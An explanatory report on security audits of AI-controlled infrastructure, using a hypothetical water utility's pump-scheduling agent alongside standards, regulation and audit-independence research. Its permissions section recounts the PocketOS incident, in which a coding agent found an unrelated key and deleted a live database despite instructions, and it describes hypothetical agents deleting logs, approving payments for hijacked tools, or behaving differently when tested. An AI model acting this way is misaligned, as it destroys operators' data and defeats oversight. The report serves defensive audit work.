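# Security audits of AI-controlled infrastructure: what they examine, and why auditing systems that may exceed human understanding is hard

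## What a security audit is, and what changes when AI controls part of the system

A security audit is an independent check of a system against stated criteria, based on evidence and ending in a written opinion. This report covers water works, power grids, data centres and company networks in which a trained model makes some of the decisions. That part of the system, the AI component, may be a forecasting model that predicts tomorrow's water demand. It may also be an AI agent, which is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure, and the developer is the organisation that trained or supplied the model. These are often different companies, and the auditor needs answers from both.

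Such systems are becoming common. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency noted that organisations increasingly build AI into the equipment that controls physical plants, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. (Newer US government documents may call the technology "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use that term for what federal law defines as AI.)

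### The parts of an audit

An audit first needs criteria, which are statements that the system must meet. They have to be exact enough for a system to fail them. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, uses fairness as an example. Nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair, but an auditor can check whether its selection rates for different groups stay within a set tolerance. Similarly, if an AI controls pumps, "the AI is safe" is too vague to test. Two testable criteria would be that the AI cannot run a pump above its rated speed and that the log shows every request that the system refused.

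For each criterion, the auditor gathers evidence such as configuration files, log extracts, staff interviews or test results. A finding records how the evidence compares with the criterion, for example that 3 of 40 sampled accounts still had access their owners no longer needed. The opinion is the auditor's overall judgement, written for people who could not do the checking themselves, such as a regulator or an insurer. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* describe much the same sequence, though an audit of an AI component usually draws on several standards. Brown, whose firm BABL AI works in this market, stresses that an opinion does not provide certainty. Its credibility depends on the auditor's independence and on a method that others can see and challenge.

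People sometimes say "audit" when they mean one of the activities that supply evidence for an audit. In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a system for an agreed time and report the ways in that they found. If they find none, the operator learns little about the ways they didn't try. A model evaluation measures how a model performs on set tasks, often far from the plant where it will work. In continuous monitoring, the operator watches the running system through alarms, dashboards and logs, and nobody signs an opinion on it.

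The main official guidance on AI in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), also lists regular audits, attack exercises, testing and monitoring as separate duties. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Brown places testing a layer below the audit, with engineers testing the system and an independent practitioner then evaluating the results. The two can overlap, because in what the profession calls a direct engagement the auditor also does the measuring.

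Auditors spend much of their time on controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a permission limit, a log or a shutdown switch. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), which is for audits of federal computer systems, has auditors assess a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness. To judge the design, an auditor asks whether the control would stop the harm if it worked as designed. To judge implementation, the auditor checks whether the operator has installed the control everywhere it should be. Operating effectiveness is harder to establish, because the auditor needs evidence that the control worked throughout the audit period, not only on the day of the visit.

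Suppose an operator requires a supervisor's approval for any pump schedule that would draw a reservoir below a set level. The rule is sensible and the software enforces it, but according to the log, one supervisor approved 600 requests in one night, a few seconds apart. The supervisor could not have reviewed the schedules at that pace, so the control does nothing despite its good design.

A control can also work every time and still be badly designed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies in 2026, gives a hypothetical example. A company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets. The system checks the agent's permissions at start-up and stores the result. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component that the agent relies on, and the agent can still call sensitive account functions because the system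 uses the stored result. The check ran as its builders intended, but they should have designed it to run at every request instead of only at start-up.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Engineers distinguish it from information technology (IT), which covers office and business systems. A stolen password that might expose files in an office could let an intruder change the chlorine dose at a waterworks. CISA and its partners therefore distinguish "security", which covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, from "safety", which covers physical harm to people and property. A security audit of OT has to trace how a security fault could lead to physical harm.

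The Purdue model is the usual map of such a plant, and it sorts equipment into levels by distance from the physical process. The table lists the levels with examples of AI use from the December 2025 guidance.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings that serve as training data |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as the small industrial computers that switch a pump on and off | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance load |
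| 2 | Control-room systems and screens for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of a fault and alert staff |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; detection of threats |

Predictive models, which turn readings into a number or a category, sit mostly at levels 0 to 3. Language models, which take in and produce text, sit mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, and they prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access back into it. An agent on the business network that sends commands to a pump controller departs from that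 design, so it needs the auditor's closest attention.

### How much the AI controls

An AI component may advise, act after a person approves, or act alone. CISA and its partners distinguish only between passive systems, which make recommendations, and active systems, which directly influence control. They urge caution with active systems because a problem can grow before staff notice it.

*Development and deployment of data driven optimization models* describes a model that advised staff at a wastewater plant in Tucson, Arizona, from April 2022 to July 2024. The model recommended settings for aeration, the blowing of air through sewage, and the staff followed it 65% of the time. That gives an auditor some reassurance, because people who sometimes decline advice are probably still reading it. Requiring approval before the AI acts depends on the same attention, although it looks stricter on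 paper. The supervisor with 600 approvals a night would satisfy that rule even without reading each request carefully. Where the AI acts alone, the auditor has to look for protection in the limits around it and in the staff's ability to step in.

The clearest current case of AI acting directly on a physical plant is in South Korea, where the state water corporation, K-water, began a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in 2020 and has since equipped 43 large water treatment plants with AI. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a set of the corporation's own slides, describes models that cover eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone. The models produce new predictions every one to five minutes and set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules.

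One example is the dosing of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink. Staff used to test the water in a laboratory, compare the result with a reference table and adjust the dose by hand. They took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. Now sensors measure temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, and one model sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as normal, very cloudy or full of algae. A regression model fitted to past data then predicts the right dose for that type. The plant applies the dose, and new readings feed into the next round.

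Visitors from the American Water Works Association saw the Hwaseong plant in November 2025, and AWWA (2025) also describes AI running the inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use. How far the AI acts alone is less clear. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports that the plant adjusts to cloudy storm water without manual intervention. In the Korean press, Asia Today's *[통합물관리, 미래를 연다②] 사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다* places K-water's plants at only the lowest of three levels of autonomy, running alongside staff on site, and gives both the second level and full autonomy as goals for 2030. The two accounts are compatible, but an auditor could not learn from either the certification or the autonomy level who can override a dose at night, or how quickly.

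The AI's degree of control also varies within a single plant. K-water's AI doses chemicals by itself, while its vibration monitoring only raises an alert when a motor seems likely to fail. An auditor therefore has to list these functions one by one.

K-water has sold its AI water management technology to a plant in Ho Chi Minh City that supplies about 380,000 households, as reported in The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam*. K-water's method has also passed the vote on a draft international standard, according to The Korea Times' *K-water signs MOU with Austin to share AI water management technology* (2026).

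### What differs from ordinary software

Plants have long run on automatic control, and an auditor can read most of it. A conventional pump controller follows a rule that somebody wrote, such as stopping the pump when the tank is above four metres. A trained model's behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules, and its developer may be unable to explain a given output. In the dosing example, if the model mistook storm water for normal water, the system would use the wrong formula even though every line of code ran as written.

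The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) went further at a Saudi gas plant owned by Aramco, where several AI controllers now directly run the unit that strips acid gases from the raw gas. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error towards a reward. It connected them to the safety functions of the existing control system, and it reports savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. The controllers could not have practised on conditions that the simulator lacked, so an auditor would want to know how faithful it was, a question that hardly arises with a rule like the one about four metres of water.

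Another difference is that a language model can respond to the same request with different actions on different days, because its engineers usually build in some randomness. A model like the one K-water uses for dosing will normally return the same number for the same readings. Auditors like to repeat a step and see the same result, but with an agent, one clean run is weak evidence about the next. Brown lists how many runs make a sufficient sample among the profession's unsettled questions.

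An agent has no authority of its own. It acts through accounts, keys and permissions that the operator gave it, often at the request of someone who has fewer permissions. In another hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC, a company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that the employee could not have deleted, and the records show the action under a trusted name.

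Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. Ordinary programs are vulnerable to it too, but an agent is more exposed because it takes instructions in plain language, and an email or web page it reads while working can contain such instructions.

### An invented water utility

The rest of this report uses the example of a hypothetical water utility with 40 pumps and an agent built on a language model. The agent reads the sensor history, sets pump schedules through a gateway (a program that passes the agent's requests to the pump controllers) and opens maintenance tickets for repair crews. It takes 10,000 actions a day, about one every nine seconds. A person would need about 167 hours to review one day's actions at one minute each, so nobody approves them individually.

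In the Purdue model, the agent sits on the business network at level 4, reads from the historian at level 3 and reaches the controllers at level 1 through the gateway. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise against much of this. They recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and managing a town's drinking water is not such a task. But they also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, and *Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026) already explains to utilities how to move from AI that offers insight to AI that acts under supervision. An auditor has to examine the system the operator runs, even if it departs from official advice.

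Any audit of this utility is difficult for two reasons. The agent may influence its own evaluation, for instance by behaving differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The auditor may also be unable to understand the agent's inner workings or its output.

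## Setting the scope, the standards and the auditor's access

Before anyone runs a test, the auditor and the operator list the AI components and whatever relies on them, record what each component may do, choose the audit criteria and agree on what the auditor may see. They also decide who pays and who may change the report. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because nobody tests a component that is missing from the list.

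### Listing the AI components and what relies on them

CISA and its partners advise operators to keep an inventory of every AI component and of the other components that rely on it. The dependent components are easy to overlook. The invented water utility would list the agent but might forget the repair crews' weekly plan, which depends on the maintenance tickets the agent opens. If the agent stopped opening tickets for a failing pump, the crews would see a short queue and assume the pumps were fine.

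Operators also acquire AI inside equipment they buy for other reasons, and that AI may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners tell operators to have suppliers describe any AI features in the contract, to ask where the models run, and to obtain a software bill of materials, which lists the parts of a program. They also want operators to control when these features are on. An auditor can check the contract and the bill of materials against purchase records and network traffic. If a new pump controller contacts its maker's cloud service every minute and the contract never mentions AI, the auditor can ask the supplier whether the controller uses it.

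Agents are harder to list because their number can change during a working day, for example when one creates sub-agents to handle parts of a task. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a registry in which each agent has its own cryptographic identity and a set of authorised roles. The operator regularly compares the registry with the agents that are running, and refuses access to any agent or key without an entry. Audit findings include unregistered agents and entries for agents that no longer run, whose keys may still work. The auditor should take the list of running agents from cloud bills or network records, not from the team that keeps the registry.

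Each entry also needs to record what the component may do. For the utility's agent, the entry would list its accounts, its model version, the data it reads, the commands it may send and the employee responsible for it. This record shows only what the operator intends, so finding out what the accounts actually allow takes a separate test.

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which helps the auditor decide where to spend time. For example, the auditor would spend far more time on pump schedules than on maintenance tickets. A schedule that starts too many pumps at once could burst a water main, which nobody can undo, whereas an unnecessary ticket wastes a crew's morning and staff can close it.

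The inventory should also show which company runs each control. CISA and its partners compare AI to cloud computing in this respect, because duties may fall to the AI system's manufacturer, the OT supplier, the firm that connected the parts or a contractor that manages them. If the utility and the supplier each believe the other reviews the gateway's alarms, nobody reviews them. An auditor can find this gap by asking both companies who reviews the alarms.

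### Choosing the criteria

No single standard covers an agent that runs pumps. In their guide to AI in operational technology (OT), CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned to the deployment of AI systems into IT environments". Five months later, in May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners still called the relevant standards immature. Their guide covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the OT guide for governance in a plant. The utility's agent sits on the business network but controls pumps, so neither guide fully covers it.

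IT and OT need different responses when something goes wrong. In an office, the safe response to a suspicious program is usually to cut it off, but in a waterworks someone also has to know what the pumps will do next. A criterion from office computing might require staff to be able to revoke the agent's access within one minute. For the utility, the auditor would have to add that the pumps then return to a fixed schedule and that the pressure stays within its normal range.

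The table compares the main candidates. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ETSI is a European standards body.

| Criteria | What they ask of an organisation | What they leave out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guide on AI in OT | An inventory, human oversight and a way back to conventional or manual control | Detailed tests for agents | Published December 2025; voluntary |
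| Joint guide on agents | A registry, narrow permissions and human approval of high-impact actions | The physical plant | Published May 2026; advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI, with a policy, clear responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether a particular agent is secure | Final since 2023; certification available |
| IEC 62443 | Division of a plant into zones, each with a target security level | Bad decisions by a model with valid access | A series; main parts final |
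| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI from design to disposal, including protection against poisoned training data | The safety of the physical process | Final |
| NIST control overlays | Existing federal security controls, adapted to uses such as single agents and groups of agents | The safety of the physical process | Proposed August 2025; still in draft in early 2026 |
| NIST agent identity work | Ways to identify agents and authorise their actions | Whether an authorised action is sensible | Concept paper, February 2026 |

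An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that the utility has a working process for managing AI risks, but a certified utility could still give its agent too much access. IEC 62443 would be more useful at the gateway because it deals with who may send commands from one part of a plant to another. It offers less protection against an agent that has valid credentials and sends a harmful command in the correct format.

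An auditor might therefore take the rules on zones from IEC 62443, those on protecting the model from ETSI EN 304 223, and the registry from the guide on agents. None of these documents states how far an agent may draw down a particular reservoir. The auditor and the plant's engineers have to write that criterion themselves. For instance, they might require the gateway to reject every schedule that would take the water below two metres.

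The guides need similar work before anyone can audit against them. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, a company wants AI to predict generator failures. It requires that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, which an auditor can measure. It also requires that false alarms be rare, but "rare" still needs a number, such as a limit of two per generator per month.

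Both sides should fix these numbers before they see any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing down the questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. It also recommends letting auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company prefers. Otherwise the utility could propose only the tests its agent already passes.

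### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act may later supply legal criteria for some of these systems. Its heaviest duties, which include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, fall on "high-risk" AI. For critical infrastructure, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The new date does not depend on when the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

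Many AI systems at a waterworks may not count as high-risk under the Act. Its list covers AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI that only optimises performance or automates a task does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

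The utility could argue that its agent only optimises pump schedules. A regulator could reply that a bad schedule might empty a reservoir the fire service relies on. If the utility answered that independent limits on the pumps would prevent this, the dispute would depend on whether those limits work, which an auditor can test.

The Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, will let the provider of even a high-risk system of this kind assess it without an outside auditor. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a utility that builds an agent around a rented model could be one. The provider would have to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Commission can require outside assessment later.

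Older systems may escape these duties altogether, because according to Legal 500, a system already in service before December 2027 comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Before the amendment passed, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who called this rule "a loophole". He warned that it would give companies a reason to put their riskiest systems on the market early. Systems for public authorities get a longer deadline rather than a lasting exemption, which may matter where a town runs its own waterworks.

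The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity lets national authorities order independent security audits of essential operators, such as large water suppliers, whether or not they use AI.

### Auditing the operator and auditing the developer

The utility can give the auditor access to its gateway, accounts and logs, but usually not to the model, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the utility only sends requests to it. An audit of the utility therefore reveals little about how the developer trained the model, or whether the developer ran its safety tests as described. It also reveals little about how well the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft or tampering.

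The auditor may not know which model is answering. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make earlier findings out of date. A developer may change the standing instructions, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. Suppose the auditor tests the utility's agent in the morning and the developer switches to a cheaper model in the evening, when demand for water is high. The tests would be poor evidence about the busiest hours, even though the logs would show the same product name.

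An audit of the developer has the opposite gap, because the developer's auditor has never seen the utility's gateway and does not know what happens when 20 of the utility's pumps start together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that makes a long chain of tool calls. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole.

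An operator can partly close the gap by asking for the developer's audit results. CISA and its partners say operators should carry out regular security audits of their AI systems or obtain proof that the supplier has done so. The utility's auditor should check which model version the supplier's audit covered, when it took place and what it excluded. The auditor can also send the model a fixed set of questions every day and look for changes in the pattern of its answers. Brundage and colleagues say a tool called stampr-AI already does something similar.

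Contracts determine how much more the operator can learn. CISA and its partners want suppliers to tell operators when they find signs that an AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The European Union will require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A small utility has little bargaining power with a large developer, so a legal duty may help it more than advice on negotiation, but only if its agent counts as high-risk.

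### Black-box, white-box and documentary access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its internals. White-box access adds the weights and the intermediate numbers that the model computes, and may also let the auditor retrain the model slightly to see what else it can do. Gray-box access gives a partial view of these internals. Documentary access lets the auditor read training records, design documents, internal test results and incident reports.

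*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can see inside a model can search for failures much more efficiently. White-box access lets an auditor calculate which small change to an input would push the model towards a bad output, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. Retraining the model slightly can also reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. Documents help the auditor decide where to look, for example by showing what the training data lacked.

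If each of the utility's 40 pumps is either on or off, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. At 10,000 tests a day, an auditor would need about 300,000 years to try each one once, even ignoring water levels, pressure and the weather. If the agent misbehaves only in one rare combination, black-box testing will probably miss it.

Deeper access also has limits, because researchers cannot yet fully explain what a large model's internal numbers mean. It matters less where the agent can do little damage. If a simple device stops any pump from exceeding its rated speed, the auditor can test the device without knowing why the agent commanded a higher speed. The argument for white-box access is therefore strongest in audits of developers, whose models may be used in thousands of systems with very different protections.

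### AI Assurance Levels

Audits of developers differ greatly in depth, and readers cannot tell from the word "audited" how deep an audit went. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors still take on trust or may miss | Cost | Feasible |
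|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several model versions, plus some internal documents and staff interviews | Much of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | Gray-box access, safety documents, samples of logs and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
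| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data and the right to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

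Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. They did not consider the two highest levels feasible when they wrote, and the dates they gave for reaching them assumed large investments soon. They compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

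A level describes how sure the auditor is of its findings, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, the auditor may report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would not prove to the utility that the model is harmless, because a more skilled tester might have found the ability, and a company that wanted to hide something could probably have done so. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

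The proposal may be biased, because several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. But they also identify errors that each level would miss, so the scale is useful to sceptical readers too. The levels apply to developers, and no equivalent scale exists for operators. The utility's auditor can still use the underlying questions and state in the report how long the work took, what access the utility gave and which of its statements the auditor accepted without checking.

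### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give auditors deep access. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Auditors who work for several competing developers might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law may prevent a company from sharing some data, and export controls may stop it from showing certain information to foreign citizens.

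Brundage and colleagues answer that other industries already share secrets with outsiders under strict terms. Before a merger, companies often let a "clean team" see confidential files and bar its members from any decision in which they could misuse the information. Auditors of AI systems could likewise work at the developer's office on monitored computers, or divide the work so that no one person sees everything.

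Technical methods could let an auditor keep its test questions secret, so that the developer cannot train a model on them, and let the developer keep the model's weights secret. The non-profit OpenMined has tested software for this purpose with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure areas inside computer chips to protect each side's material from the other. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials have so far covered only small systems that were not in real use.

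The same conflict arises at the utility. Its network diagrams and equipment lists stay valuable to attackers for years, as CISA and its partners point out. An auditor who copies them to a laptop creates a new risk for the plant. The two sides can agree that the auditor will read the documents on site and take away only notes.

Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for large ones. A start-up may decide not to release a product if it first has to spend $300,000 on an audit. The cost per customer is small for a widely used model, since a $600,000 audit comes to $600 each if 1,000 utilities use it. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some costs, though rising stakes may lead auditors to do more. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, so the shortage of skilled people may be harder to solve than the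 cost.

### Who pays, and who may edit the report

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report good news, even if nobody asks for it. The best-known experiment on this problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment over two years with 473 plants and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they paid the assigned auditors more for accurate readings.

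Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Their more honest reports also led the plants they audited to reduce their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. It also depended on a measurement that a second technician could repeat. Another auditor could similarly recheck a sample of the utility's account permissions or log entries, but nobody has an instrument that measures how the agent would behave in a future drought. Independent payment would make the utility's auditor more willing to report bad news, but it would not make the agent's behavior easier to predict.

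Brundage and colleagues say payment should not depend on the audit's result, but they consider this rule too weak on its own because the auditor may still hope for more work. They also suggest that an audit firm should not depend heavily on one client (other professions often use a threshold of 10% or 15% of annual fees) and should keep consulting separate from auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company and should wait for a period before moving between the company and the audit firm. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Insurers are one candidate, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is still little evidence on such alternatives, and the proposal does not choose one.

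The contract should also specify how the company may respond to a draft of the audit report. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to the findings, but not steer the conclusions. The auditor records the company's objections and includes them in the final report where appropriate. If the draft gives the wrong number for a pump, the utility can have it corrected. If the utility thinks a finding about its gateway is too harsh, it can add its reasons, but the finding stays unless new evidence changes the auditor's mind.

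The contract also has to cover a refusal of access. If the utility will not show the gateway's settings and gives no good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it rather than leave that part out. Brundage and colleagues recommend this approach, known as an adverse inference. They also propose that the board and senior executives receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

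## Checking identities, permissions and network boundaries

Once the registry is complete, the auditor has to find out what each agent can do and compare that with what its work requires. The usual standard is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task requires.

Auditors look for an agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can actually do, whether directly or through other programs. These can exceed the agent's listed permissions, because it may find a password in a file or ask another program to do something it cannot do itself.

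### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine coding task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a key, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete live data.

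The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS also lost access to its recent backups, which Crane says Railway kept in the same volume, so it had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people came to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data.

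Crane wrote that every Railway key was in effect a master key, because nobody could limit what it allowed. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes four kinds of access, some limited to a single project, and says this key had the broadest. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious. Each side had reasons to blame the other, but both agree that a key made for a small job could delete everything.

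An auditor who had asked PocketOS for the agent's permissions would not have heard about this key. To find it, the auditor would have had to search every file the agent could read, then ask Railway what each key allowed. Railway's protection against mistakes would also have been easy to misjudge. Deletions through its website could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. A test on the website alone would have passed. (Railway has since extended the delay to both.)

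The agent's instructions did forbid destructive commands that the user had not requested. But the instructions did not change what the key could do.

### Identities and credentials

Each agent needs its own identity so that the operator can limit or stop it without affecting others. ASD's ACSC and its partners want every agent to prove its registered identity, with its own key, whenever it contacts a service or another agent. CISA and its partners add that logs should distinguish an AI's identity from those of staff and ordinary machines. The auditor can ask the utility to disable one agent's key for a few minutes. If a second agent also stops, the two share a key. If an engineer can no longer log in, the agent has been using the engineer's account.

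Comparing the registry with the running agents can still miss an automation that an employee built with their own access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this a shadow agent. Its requests to other systems may carry only a generic key, which doesn't show that they come from an agent. The auditor can look for shadow agents in the list of outside applications that staff have connected to their accounts, and in network traffic to AI developers' servers. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy rules drive people to build agents in secret, so the auditor can also ask how long registration takes. If it takes six weeks, the registry is probably incomplete.

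An agent can also gain access that its registry entry doesn't list, without any change to its code. For example, an agent may be approved to read calendars and later be connected to email. The auditor should compare each agent's current tools with the ones the operator approved.

Credentials are the keys and tokens that an agent presents to other systems, and they should expire quickly. Working at the same pace as the utility's agent, a thief could make about 70 requests with a key that lasts ten minutes and 3.65 million with one that lasts a year. The auditor checks a list of live credentials with their issue and expiry dates, and can also save a token and try to use it after it expires.

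Short token lifetimes help less if the agent holds a permanent key that it can exchange for new tokens, since a thief would take that key instead. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the credential that proves which program is running from the authority to act. The program first proves its identity, and a separate service then decides whether to issue a token for the particular action. The operator should also cancel each token when the work ends. If the agent finishes a schedule in two minutes, a ten-minute token would otherwise leave eight minutes of unneeded access.

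### A fresh decision for each request

The customer support agent in the first section had a stale permission, which the system checked only at start-up. To prevent this, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a central policy service that approves or denies every request based on the agent's identity, the action and the object. Another program, such as the utility's gateway, then carries out or blocks the request.

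This need not slow the utility down much. If each decision takes a twentieth of a second, 10,000 decisions add about eight minutes of waiting, spread over a day. A twentieth of a second may be too long for fast control loops inside a plant, but it is short enough for the agent's schedules.

To test the policy service, the auditor has the utility withdraw a permission while the agent is running, and the agent then repeats the request. If the request still succeeds an hour later, some program is using a stored permission decision. The auditor should also switch off the policy service in a test environment. New requests should then fail, because a gateway that lets everything through during a fault gives attackers a reason to cause one.

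The decision to allow or refuse a request has to be made outside the model. Developers can train models to refuse many improper requests, which leaves fewer for other controls to catch, but Surapani and colleagues point out that this training makes refusal likely, not certain. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told a conference in October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026).

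Moving the check into ordinary software is not enough if the same program also handles untrusted text, because an attacker who takes over the program can switch off the check. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four popular open-source agents and found this weakness in the file controls of all four. Operating systems solved a similar problem decades ago by having a protected core control which files an ordinary program may open.

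A check placed close to the model can use information about the task, such as which reservoir the agent is trying to refill, but the agent may find a way around it. One placed close to the pumps is hard to avoid, but it may receive only a valid key and a list of speeds. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

An agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners would bar it from passing on its authority without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The auditor should check the agent's rights in the identity system and who can edit the files from which the policy service reads its rules. If the agent can edit those files, it can give itself any permission without changing its account. The same problem arises if it can create a sub-agent with more rights than its own.

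### The confused deputy

The agent in the first section that deleted firewall logs was a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misused. ASD's ACSC and its partners give another, hypothetical example in which a company lets an agent handle procurement. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved. This triggers no alerts because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

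The company could have reduced the damage by regularly reviewing the agent's access, since the agent probably did not need all of it. Deciding on each payment separately would not have been enough if the policy service checked only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, because it always may. The service also has to check on whose behalf the agent is acting. Here the agent was acting for the minor tool, which had no right to approve a payment, so the service should have refused.

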